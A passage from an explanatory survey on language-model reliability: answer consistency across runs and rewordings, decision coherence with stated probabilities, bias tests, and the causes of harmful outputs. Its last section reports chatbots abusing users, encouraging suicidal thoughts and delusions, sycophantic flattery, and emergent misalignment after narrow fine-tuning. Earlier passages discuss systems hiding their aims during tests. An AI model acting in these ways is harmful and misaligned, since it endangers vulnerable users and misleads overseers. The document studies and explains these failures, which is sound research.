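| 100% on half the questions, 80% on the other half | over 99.99% | 58% |
| 100% on nine questions in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Raising an average success rate p to the power k gives the lowest pass^k compatible with that average. The true figure can be anywhere from p^k to p.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is right, and pass^4, the chance that all four are. It ran 18 recent models six times each on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Both scores are calculated over sets of four runs picked from the six. If a model gets five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets leave out the failure, so its pass^4 on that prompt is 33%, while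 its pass@4 is 100%.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries were independent, it would have been right on all four of four tries (pass^4) for 91.5% of prompts, but it was for 97.5%. It was right at least once in four tries (pass@4) for 97.9%. Nearly all of its failures were therefore on prompts it got wrong every time, so asking again would rarely have helped. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, was much less consistent. It was right on 74.8% of single tries, with a pass^4 of 60.9% and a pass@4 of 85.4%.

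### Changing the wording

A reworded question is a different sequence of tokens, so the model computes different probabilities for its answer. Training encourages similar answers to questions that mean the same thing, but nothing in the network forces the answers to match.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this on 46 models. They started from IFEval, a popular set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Their version, IFEval++, has ten closely related prompts for each test case, and a model gets credit only if it meets the requirements on all ten. Relative to IFEval, scores fell by 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and by 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score of GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% to about 78%.

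Not all of these losses come from wording. Some of the related prompts only rephrase the original, but others add a formatting instruction or change the task a little. In one case, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", which is harder to satisfy. Requiring a model to pass all ten prompts also lowers any score below 100%. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. It actually passed all ten in 78%, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. The study is better evidence that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to consistency, since Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

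Kelly and colleagues also varied their prompts. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture but require the same skill. Under their strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it succeeds on all sixteen runs, four for each prompt. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had the required skills, since each had some success in every family.

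Failing one prompt in a family was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others. If failures on the four prompts were independent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4% on the strict measure, and it actually scored 80.5%. Results from repeated runs of the same prompt are far more alike than results from different prompts in a family. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may miscount them every time and still count correctly in a similar picture. A user who gets a suspicious answer may therefore learn more by asking a slightly different question than by repeating the same one.

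However, models from different companies shared some failures. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but few failed on the other three. So a second model from another company won't necessarily catch the first one's mistake.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and more reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

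The test includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody measured how often people would succeed sixteen times in a row. On a single try, human volunteers working without tools got 91% of the original prompts right, which is lower than the best models' accuracy.

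Consistency matters more for agents, which are models that take actions with tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton, tested agents built on 15 models. One of the two benchmarks has open-ended tasks that often require web searches, and the other has simulated customer-service requests. The study scores each agent on twelve measures, one of which is the consistency of its outcomes. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a fraction p of runs, this is

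consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. In an early version of the study, an error in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the corrected results, lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

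An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent, so these scores mean little without accuracy figures. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and had a consistency of 0.80. Another had a lower consistency, 0.71, but completed 71.1% of its tasks, and most customers would surely prefer it.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions and divided each agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The agents handled tool timeouts and error messages better, with 13 of the 15 scoring at least 0.90 on that measure, compared with six for rewording. This is a problem for deployment because users reword requests far more often than a well-run database fails.

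In these tests, accuracy improved much faster than reliability from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the open-ended tasks. Newer models have come out since, and consistency can improve quickly, at least on short questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable's score on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

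### Steady errors and erratic errors

An error that recurs on every run calls for a different response from one that appears only on some runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues studied which kind would dominate as models become more capable. Many safety researchers worry more about a powerful system that consistently pursues the wrong aim than about one that makes unpredictable mistakes, which would cause harm more like industrial accidents. The "hot mess" in the title refers to the unpredictable system.

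Their measure builds on the split of error into bias² and variance. They add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The measure is easiest to understand for pass/fail tests. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose a model takes two tests 30 times each, failing the first every time and the second 15 times. The total error is 1 + 0.5 and the total variance is 0 + 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or one-sixth. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure would pass on a rerun, because 15 of the 45 failures come from the second test, which the model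 passes half the time.

Hägele and colleagues use this kind of squared error for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a logarithmic version based on the probability that the model gives each option. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

Hägele and colleagues found that models made more erratic errors on questions where they reasoned for longer on average. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, the researchers split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were more erratic in the longer runs. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet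 4. The finding therefore applies to runs that happen to go on longer than usual, and isn't a reason to avoid giving a model more time.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as erratic or slightly more so on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was erratic.

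The paper soon drew criticism from RobertM (2026), whose post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects first to the word "incoherence". Most readers take it to mean muddled behaviour, but under the paper's measure a model with almost no errors counts as highly incoherent if those errors are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The algebra supports this objection, because error-incoherence on a single pass/fail test equals p, the success rate. A model that improves from passing one run in ten to nine in ten therefore goes from 10% incoherent to 90%.

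In the discussion under the post, a member of the paper's team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the five authors, accepted the point about the broken model and apologized for sloppy parts of the paper's accompanying blog post. The revised blog post specifies that the measure concerns only the makeup of the errors.

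RobertM also objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although the overall results were mixed or leaned the other way. Sohl-Dickstein replied that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three main settings. But one of those was the mathematical exercise with small models, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by their own impressions. Only the third setting tested ordinary language models of different sizes, and its results were mixed. RobertM has the stronger case here, and the revised post describes the relationship as "inconsistent".

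A third dispute is over what such tests can show about much more capable systems. RobertM argues that they provide almost no evidence, partly because a system hiding its aims could look friendly but erratic when tested. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, and that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. The point about bias holds only if the test includes a situation in which the system acts on its hidden aim.

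*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning is correlated with more varied answers, but offers a different explanation. A short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can be made to support nearly any of them. The variation would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing longer and shorter runs doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that erratic errors have at least three causes, each with its own fix, and that a single number can't distinguish them.

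These criticisms don't affect the most practically useful result, which is that averaging several answers reduces error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. With E answers in a group, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original value, as theory predicts, and the bias didn't change. If a model's error is 0.10, with 0.04 from bias² and 0.06 from variance, averaging six answers reduces it to 0.05, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.04. Voting over several answers relies on the same effect. Both methods require a task that the model can repeat without consequences, and an agent that sends payments or deletes files usually gets only one attempt.

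## Beliefs and choices that do not fit together

An agent that gets only one chance to send a payment or delete a file has to choose before it knows the outcome. Under the expected utility rule, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. A model with accurate probabilities can still break this rule, because nothing in the network forces its choices to follow from the probabilities it states.

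### From a probability to a decision

The simplest case has two actions, ACT and HOLD, and an event with probability p. Acting is right if the event happens, and holding is right if it doesn't. A false positive, which means acting when the event doesn't happen, costs c_FP. A false negative, which means holding when it does, costs c_FN. The expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) · c_FP

holding: p · c_FN

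They are equal when p is

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Acting is cheaper on average above this threshold, and holding is cheaper below it.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. The university can offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of a dropout is above a threshold, p*, of 100/1,100, or 0.091. An adviser who sees a 30% chance should therefore offer it, because the expected cost is 70, against 300 for doing nothing. If the two costs were swapped, p* would be 0.909 and the same adviser should not offer support.

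The rule takes the 30% as given, although it is probably too low for a student who has failed everything.

### Small models that act against their own estimates

Yamin and colleagues tested whether six small models follow this rule. The models have roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters and come from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Organizations use such models when data can't leave their premises or when each answer has to be cheap and fast. The test has ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. For each case, the researchers first asked the model five times for the probability of the event and averaged the answers. These prompts didn't mention any costs. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action.

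Each case came with five pairs of costs and eight framings. In one framing, the student's case becomes a bet with a stake of 100 that wins 1,000 if the student drops out. In another, it is an insurance policy with a premium of 100 and a payout of 1,100. In a third, it is a choice between a flat fee of 100 and a payment of 1,100 due only if the student drops out. A more abstract framing has no amounts and says only that one mistake is ten times as bad as the other. The threshold is 0.091 in all of these framings, but it never appears in the prompt. With two repetitions, this makes 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

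The design separates two errors that a simple accuracy score would mix. A model may change its estimate of how likely the student is to drop out when the prompt includes the costs, although the cost of support is no evidence about dropout risk. Or it may choose an action that contradicts the probability it gave in the same reply.

Some change in the probability is only sampling noise. Yamin and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating prompts, and removed it with the formula

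excess shift = √(measured shift² − noise²)

If the average shift is 0.20 and noise alone would produce 0.09, the excess is 0.18. When the untrained models answered without written reasoning, their excess shift was between 0.16 and 0.24, so merely mentioning the stakes moved their probabilities by about 20 percentage points.

The models also contradicted themselves in an even more basic way. Between a quarter and a half of each model's direct decisions went against the probability it gave in the same reply, and choosing at random would do so half the time. Larger models did hardly any better. Written reasoning helped the stronger models. When the prompt told them to work out the expected value of each option, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models made this error in only 5% to 8% of cases. The other three still made it in 15% to 50%, even with a worked example in the prompt. The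 Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the figures for direct answers show how small models decide without working anything out first and are weak evidence about leading models.

### What training changed

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples of coherent replies. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it, and none included the true outcome. This training teaches the step from belief to action without making the beliefs more accurate. Some models learned to give short, direct answers, and others to write out the calculation.

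To test whether the models had learned the rule or only some familiar formats, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training, and two of the eight framings out of each training run. In half of the runs, the two missing framings were of the same type, such as betting and trading, so training included no similar framing.

After being trained to answer directly, models contradicted themselves less often in every comparison. The improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects, where five of the six models had error rates within three percentage points of their rates on familiar subjects and the sixth did better. New framings were harder, and error rates were still 16% to 43% on wholly new types of framing. For example, a model could apply the rule to an unfamiliar kind of medical case but fail when someone described the same decision as a bet.

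The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern. New framings added at most 0.02 to the excess shift, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. Still, the excess shift never exceeded 0.12 in the models trained to answer directly.

Training on written calculations gave the most coherent decisions. On familiar framings, the three stronger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases. But on new types of framing, three models did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step. Training seems to have replaced a fairly general method with a narrower one. Other training methods might generalize better, but these results give little support for promising rationality on every input. The problem appeared even with a one-line rule and only eight ways of describing the decision, and users can invent many more.

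### Checking whether a decision is possible

Real requests often leave out essential information. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in half of the cases. In the student's case, the prompt gave the cost of a missed dropout but replaced the cost of unnecessary support with the fact that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The threshold can't be calculated without both costs, so the model should give a probability, identify the missing cost and decline to choose.

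When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified what information was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always claiming to have enough information would have scored 50%. After training on this task, direct answers were right in 85% of cases for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the other models. However, the trained models misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases where nothing was missing. Learning to check for missing information and make the decision in one reply had made the decision less reliable.

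The researchers therefore combined two trained models in a routed system. The first checks whether the decision has all the information it needs. If a cost is missing, it names it and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second model, which writes out the calculation and chooses. An answer counted as correct if it was right about what was missing and, when nothing was missing, if its choice fit the stated probability. For five of the six model families and sizes, the routed system had the highest overall accuracy, 88% to 99%. A single model trained to answer directly scored 78% to 94%. For the smallest Gemma, the two approaches were within two percentage points.

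This arrangement can fail because the second model has no option to decline. If the first model wrongly passes it an incomplete case, the system will choose anyway. The experiment also tested for only two possible gaps, both of them numbers. An adviser may be missing something other than a number, such as a third course of action that nobody listed.

Once the probability and both costs are known, a few lines of code can apply the rule without error. Most of the difficulty for a language model is in recognizing which number in a paragraph is the probability and which are the costs.

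### Do larger models act on what they state?

Ordinary question-answering tests can't measure this gap. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that these tests treat the stated belief and the scored answer as the same thing, so there is no separate action to compare with the belief.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having them bet. The first bet was on a fair coin, in a market that put the chance of heads at 25%. Someone with $100 who values every dollar equally should stake all of it on heads. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth should stake a third. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right, so they could do the mathematics.

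The models did much worse when they had to supply the probability themselves. Pal and colleagues asked them for probabilities on real forecasting questions, such as whether a leading AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027. In a separate prompt, they gave the models the market's odds and asked for a bet. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Treating the market's odds as evidence and moving towards them would justify a smaller bet or none, but not a bet on the other side. The direction of the bets was about 90% correlated between the two utility functions, so they weren't random, and something other than the stated probabilities was guiding them.

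In a second test, the models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was weak for most models and close to zero for some. A third test challenged the models' answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at defending answers they were confident in and giving up ones they doubted, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models. On average, consistency had a correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, compared with 0.51 with accuracy on the task. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they don't support the hope that fixing calibration would also fix decisions.

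Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts to write short programs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They picked the tasks so that a model would succeed at half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but it nearly always accepted contracts when its estimate was above a consistent threshold and declined them when it was below. The models' poor decisions came from these inflated estimates rather than from a failure to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to its failures by accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

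This test was more lenient than the others. Yamin and colleagues calculated the correct threshold from the stated costs, while Barkan and colleagues looked for whichever threshold best fitted each model's decisions. They also worked out a utility function for each model and found that utility always rose with wealth, as it should for a rational agent. But their method could not have found anything else. If u(w) is the utility of having w dollars and p is the model's threshold at that point, then

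u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))

The multiplier is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar must add some utility. The evidence therefore comes from the consistency of the thresholds.

The format probably also explains part of the disagreement. In the contract experiment, the model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line, so the probability was part of the input when it chose. In the betting experiment, the two came from separate conversations. Pal and colleagues found a hint that this matters. Asking open models to add a confidence figure to their first answer made their later behaviour more consistent with their confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gain was 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.01 when they used token probabilities. Giving both in the same reply does not guarantee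 consistency, since the small models contradicted themselves within a single reply.

The best evidence about stronger models comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. The method doesn't require knowing how a model values each outcome. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in some of them. If the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than the others given a 30% chance, its diagnoses must reflect information that the 30% estimate left out.

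This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the effect was often small. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's true condition by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama. As the stated probability rose, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed this test. The strongest models thus came fairly close to acting on their stated probabilities. But the researchers didn't tell the models how serious each mistake would be, so the study doesn't show that they would use that information correctly.

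Even these models had trouble keeping their probabilities consistent with each other. For example, if half the patients like this one smoke, and the risk is 40% for smokers and 20% for the others, the overall risk must be 30%. All the models typically broke this kind of rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and none was consistently the best. A model can therefore act sensibly on each probability it gives even when those probabilities can't all be right. Making all of a model's beliefs perfectly coherent would also take an impractical amount of computing.

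### Tests of human biases

Researchers have tested language models with questions that psychologists use to study errors in human judgment. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 models 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases, varied the details and wording, and collected about 2.8 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. GPT-4.1's share was close to o4-mini's. Most of the reduction in bias from increasing model size came below 32 billion parameters.

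Models can differ greatly in how prone they are to framing bias. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, with a success rate of 89%, but the second sounds better. On scenarios of this type, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the biased answer 68% of the time, its successor 2.0 Flash 32% and o4-mini 6%. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, including the tendency to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, but they increased the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain.

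Some of the answers that count as biased are defensible. In another example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so Knipper and colleagues treat the safe choice as a bias. But maximizing expected utility doesn't require maximizing coins. A player who has only 60 coins, and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, should take the 100. The scenarios about stereotypes have a similar problem. In one, the model has to say which of two people is more likely to be a photographer, given a description of their clothes, and "either" counts as the unbiased answer. Clothes do provide weak evidence of a person's job, so part of the models' especially bad score on this bias may reflect reasonable inference.

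In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou and colleagues compare language models with people on questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from psychology, economics and other fields. One question describes a wealthy, career-minded man picked at random from 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and asks whether he is a nurse or a doctor. The description would have to fit doctors 199 times as well as nurses to make the odds even, so "nurse" is the better answer. The larger models beat the human average on many such problems but did worse in games where they had to anticipate another player. Only Google's text-bison scored higher than people in the games overall, with 0.78 against 0.72.

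The newest models in that comparison are from 2024, so these rankings are out of date. Many of the questions are well known, so the answers may have been in the models' training text. Some of the scores come from models' descriptions of themselves, which don't show that the models make decisions rationally.

### Is a stated probability a belief?

If a model states one probability but bets according to another, it isn't clear which is its belief. Keeling and Street distinguish two traditional views of degrees of belief. On the first, degrees of belief are real mental states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. On the second, they are a construct that an economist infers from a person's choices. On the second view, the bets would be the better guide to the model's belief, and the stated number would be a bad report of it. The first view leaves open whether the model has any such state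 at all, and good calibration wouldn't settle that, because a model could be calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Pal and colleagues think two explanations of their results are both partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may be poor, or the model may have no single fixed confidence to measure. The methods gave different results in the test where users challenged answers. Gemma and Llama were about equally consistent when confidence was measured by repeated sampling, but Gemma was much more consistent when confidence was measured by token probabilities.

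The medical study by Yamin and colleagues replaces the philosophical question with an empirical one, whether a roughly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities could have made the same choices. If a model fails this test, it is not acting on its stated probabilities alone. Passing shows only that the test found no inconsistency in those cases, and a model that was deliberately deceiving its users could also pass.

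A model's stated confidence may also measure something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the model was correct. Abstaining was only loosely related to knowledge. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the factual questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. A developer who wants to use a model's stated probability to decide when a human should step in therefore has to check it against that model's behaviour on that kind of task.

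Expected utility depends on values as well as probabilities, and models' statements about values can be just as unreliable. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra compared models' stated values with the actions they choose, using 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They found substantial mismatches, which varied with the model and the situation, so a model's stated values are weak evidence of what it will do.

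## How models come to produce harmful outputs

Models sometimes do harmful things, whatever values they state. Chatbots have abused users and encouraged their delusions, and agents have broken into computer systems without permission. A model may produce harmful output because it imitates hostile text from its training, loses its usual character during a conversation, or goes along with a user's dangerous beliefs. Training on one narrow kind of bad example can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In some cases the main fault lies with people who changed the model's instructions or rewarded it for the wrong thing.

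### Hostile text in the training data

A base model continues text of any kind, and its training text includes many quarrels, threats and rants. Post-training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful assistant, but doesn't erase what it learned about other characters.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, often called "Sydney", its internal name, is the best-known example. Soon after its launch in February 2023, it wrote angry replies to users who contradicted it and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The company then limited each conversation to five turns. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a 2023 LessWrong post, treats such outbursts as the inevitable result of training on so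 much emotional human writing.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with questions about the problems of older adults when it told the student to die. Google called the reply nonsensical, said it violated company policy and promised to prevent similar ones, but did not identify a cause in its statement. The message was fluent and resembled abuse that people write online, so imitation is a plausible explanation. Chance may also have played a part, since even a very unlikely reply will eventually occur across so many conversations.

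OpenAI researchers have traced some malicious behaviour to characters in the training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on bad advice. They used a second network to break down the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, into 2.1 million "features", each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after this training, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most affected its behaviour.

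The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the others were associated with sarcasm. The experiment shows that a model can draw on characters from its training text when it misbehaves, but not that Bing or Gemini did so.

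### Drift away from the assistant

A model can also leave its assistant character gradually. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as 275 different characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the model keeps to its usual character.

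Another model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

The model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply. It explained only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results suggest that the model does not gather momentum as it drifts. In a long emotional conversation, the user keeps sending messages that draw the model away, but a practical how-to question tends to bring it back.

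Replies near the assistant end of the scale were very rarely followed by harmful ones, and the correlation between a reply's position on the scale and the rate of later harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Leaving the assistant character doesn't always cause harm, though. The characters "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon is more likely to do harm.

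To test whether the drift was a cause of the harm, Lu and colleagues prevented it with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant direction (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3v and the position becomes 5. Nothing changes if the position is already above 5. Capping worked best when applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 16 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3. On a set of prompts written to make models misbehave, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

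In one case study, Llama gradually claimed a special relationship with a simulated user in distress and finally encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the model recognized the distress and suggested that the user also seek contact with other people. The study used simulated users and did not test leading models or models trained to reason, so the size of the effect in current products may be quite different.

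In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. Its example, quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, was that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards.

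OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports progress on this problem. In tests built from difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company also had a model write short notes about serious warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. However, the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 64% to 96%, and the first would leave ten times as many unsafe responses as the second.

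### Agreement with false or dangerous beliefs

Some harmful replies are friendly and agree with whatever the user believes, a tendency called sycophancy. In another case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen was cautious at first, but as it drifted, it began agreeing with the user. It replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real", and then called the user a pioneer. With capping, it gave more measured answers to the same messages.

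A developer can also train sycophancy into a model by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The model learned what the new reward encouraged, so the failure lay in the training target and the decision to release the update.

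Training a model to be sycophantic can also make it worse in other ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, one of which consisted of sycophantic answers. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

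shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. For example, if the rate of misbehavior rises from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.5, because the rate has gone halfway from 20% to 100%. After training on sycophantic answers, the average score was 0.33, excluding sycophancy itself.

### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money and argued for the eradication of humanity. About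 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were malicious.

Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice, like training on bad code, can make a model broadly malicious. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained models on answers that were correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. Wrong answers in any of the fields had this effect on GPT-4o, but correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests as in the normal version.

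Wang and colleagues suggest that the toxic persona feature and the related sarcastic features explain why bad behavior spreads beyond the kind of examples used in training. A model learns many characters in pretraining, some of which would plausibly write bad code or give bad advice. Strengthening such a character makes the bad examples easier to predict, so training on them strengthens the character, including its other habits.

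The same team also found an apparently easy remedy. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave malicious answers 0.1% of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

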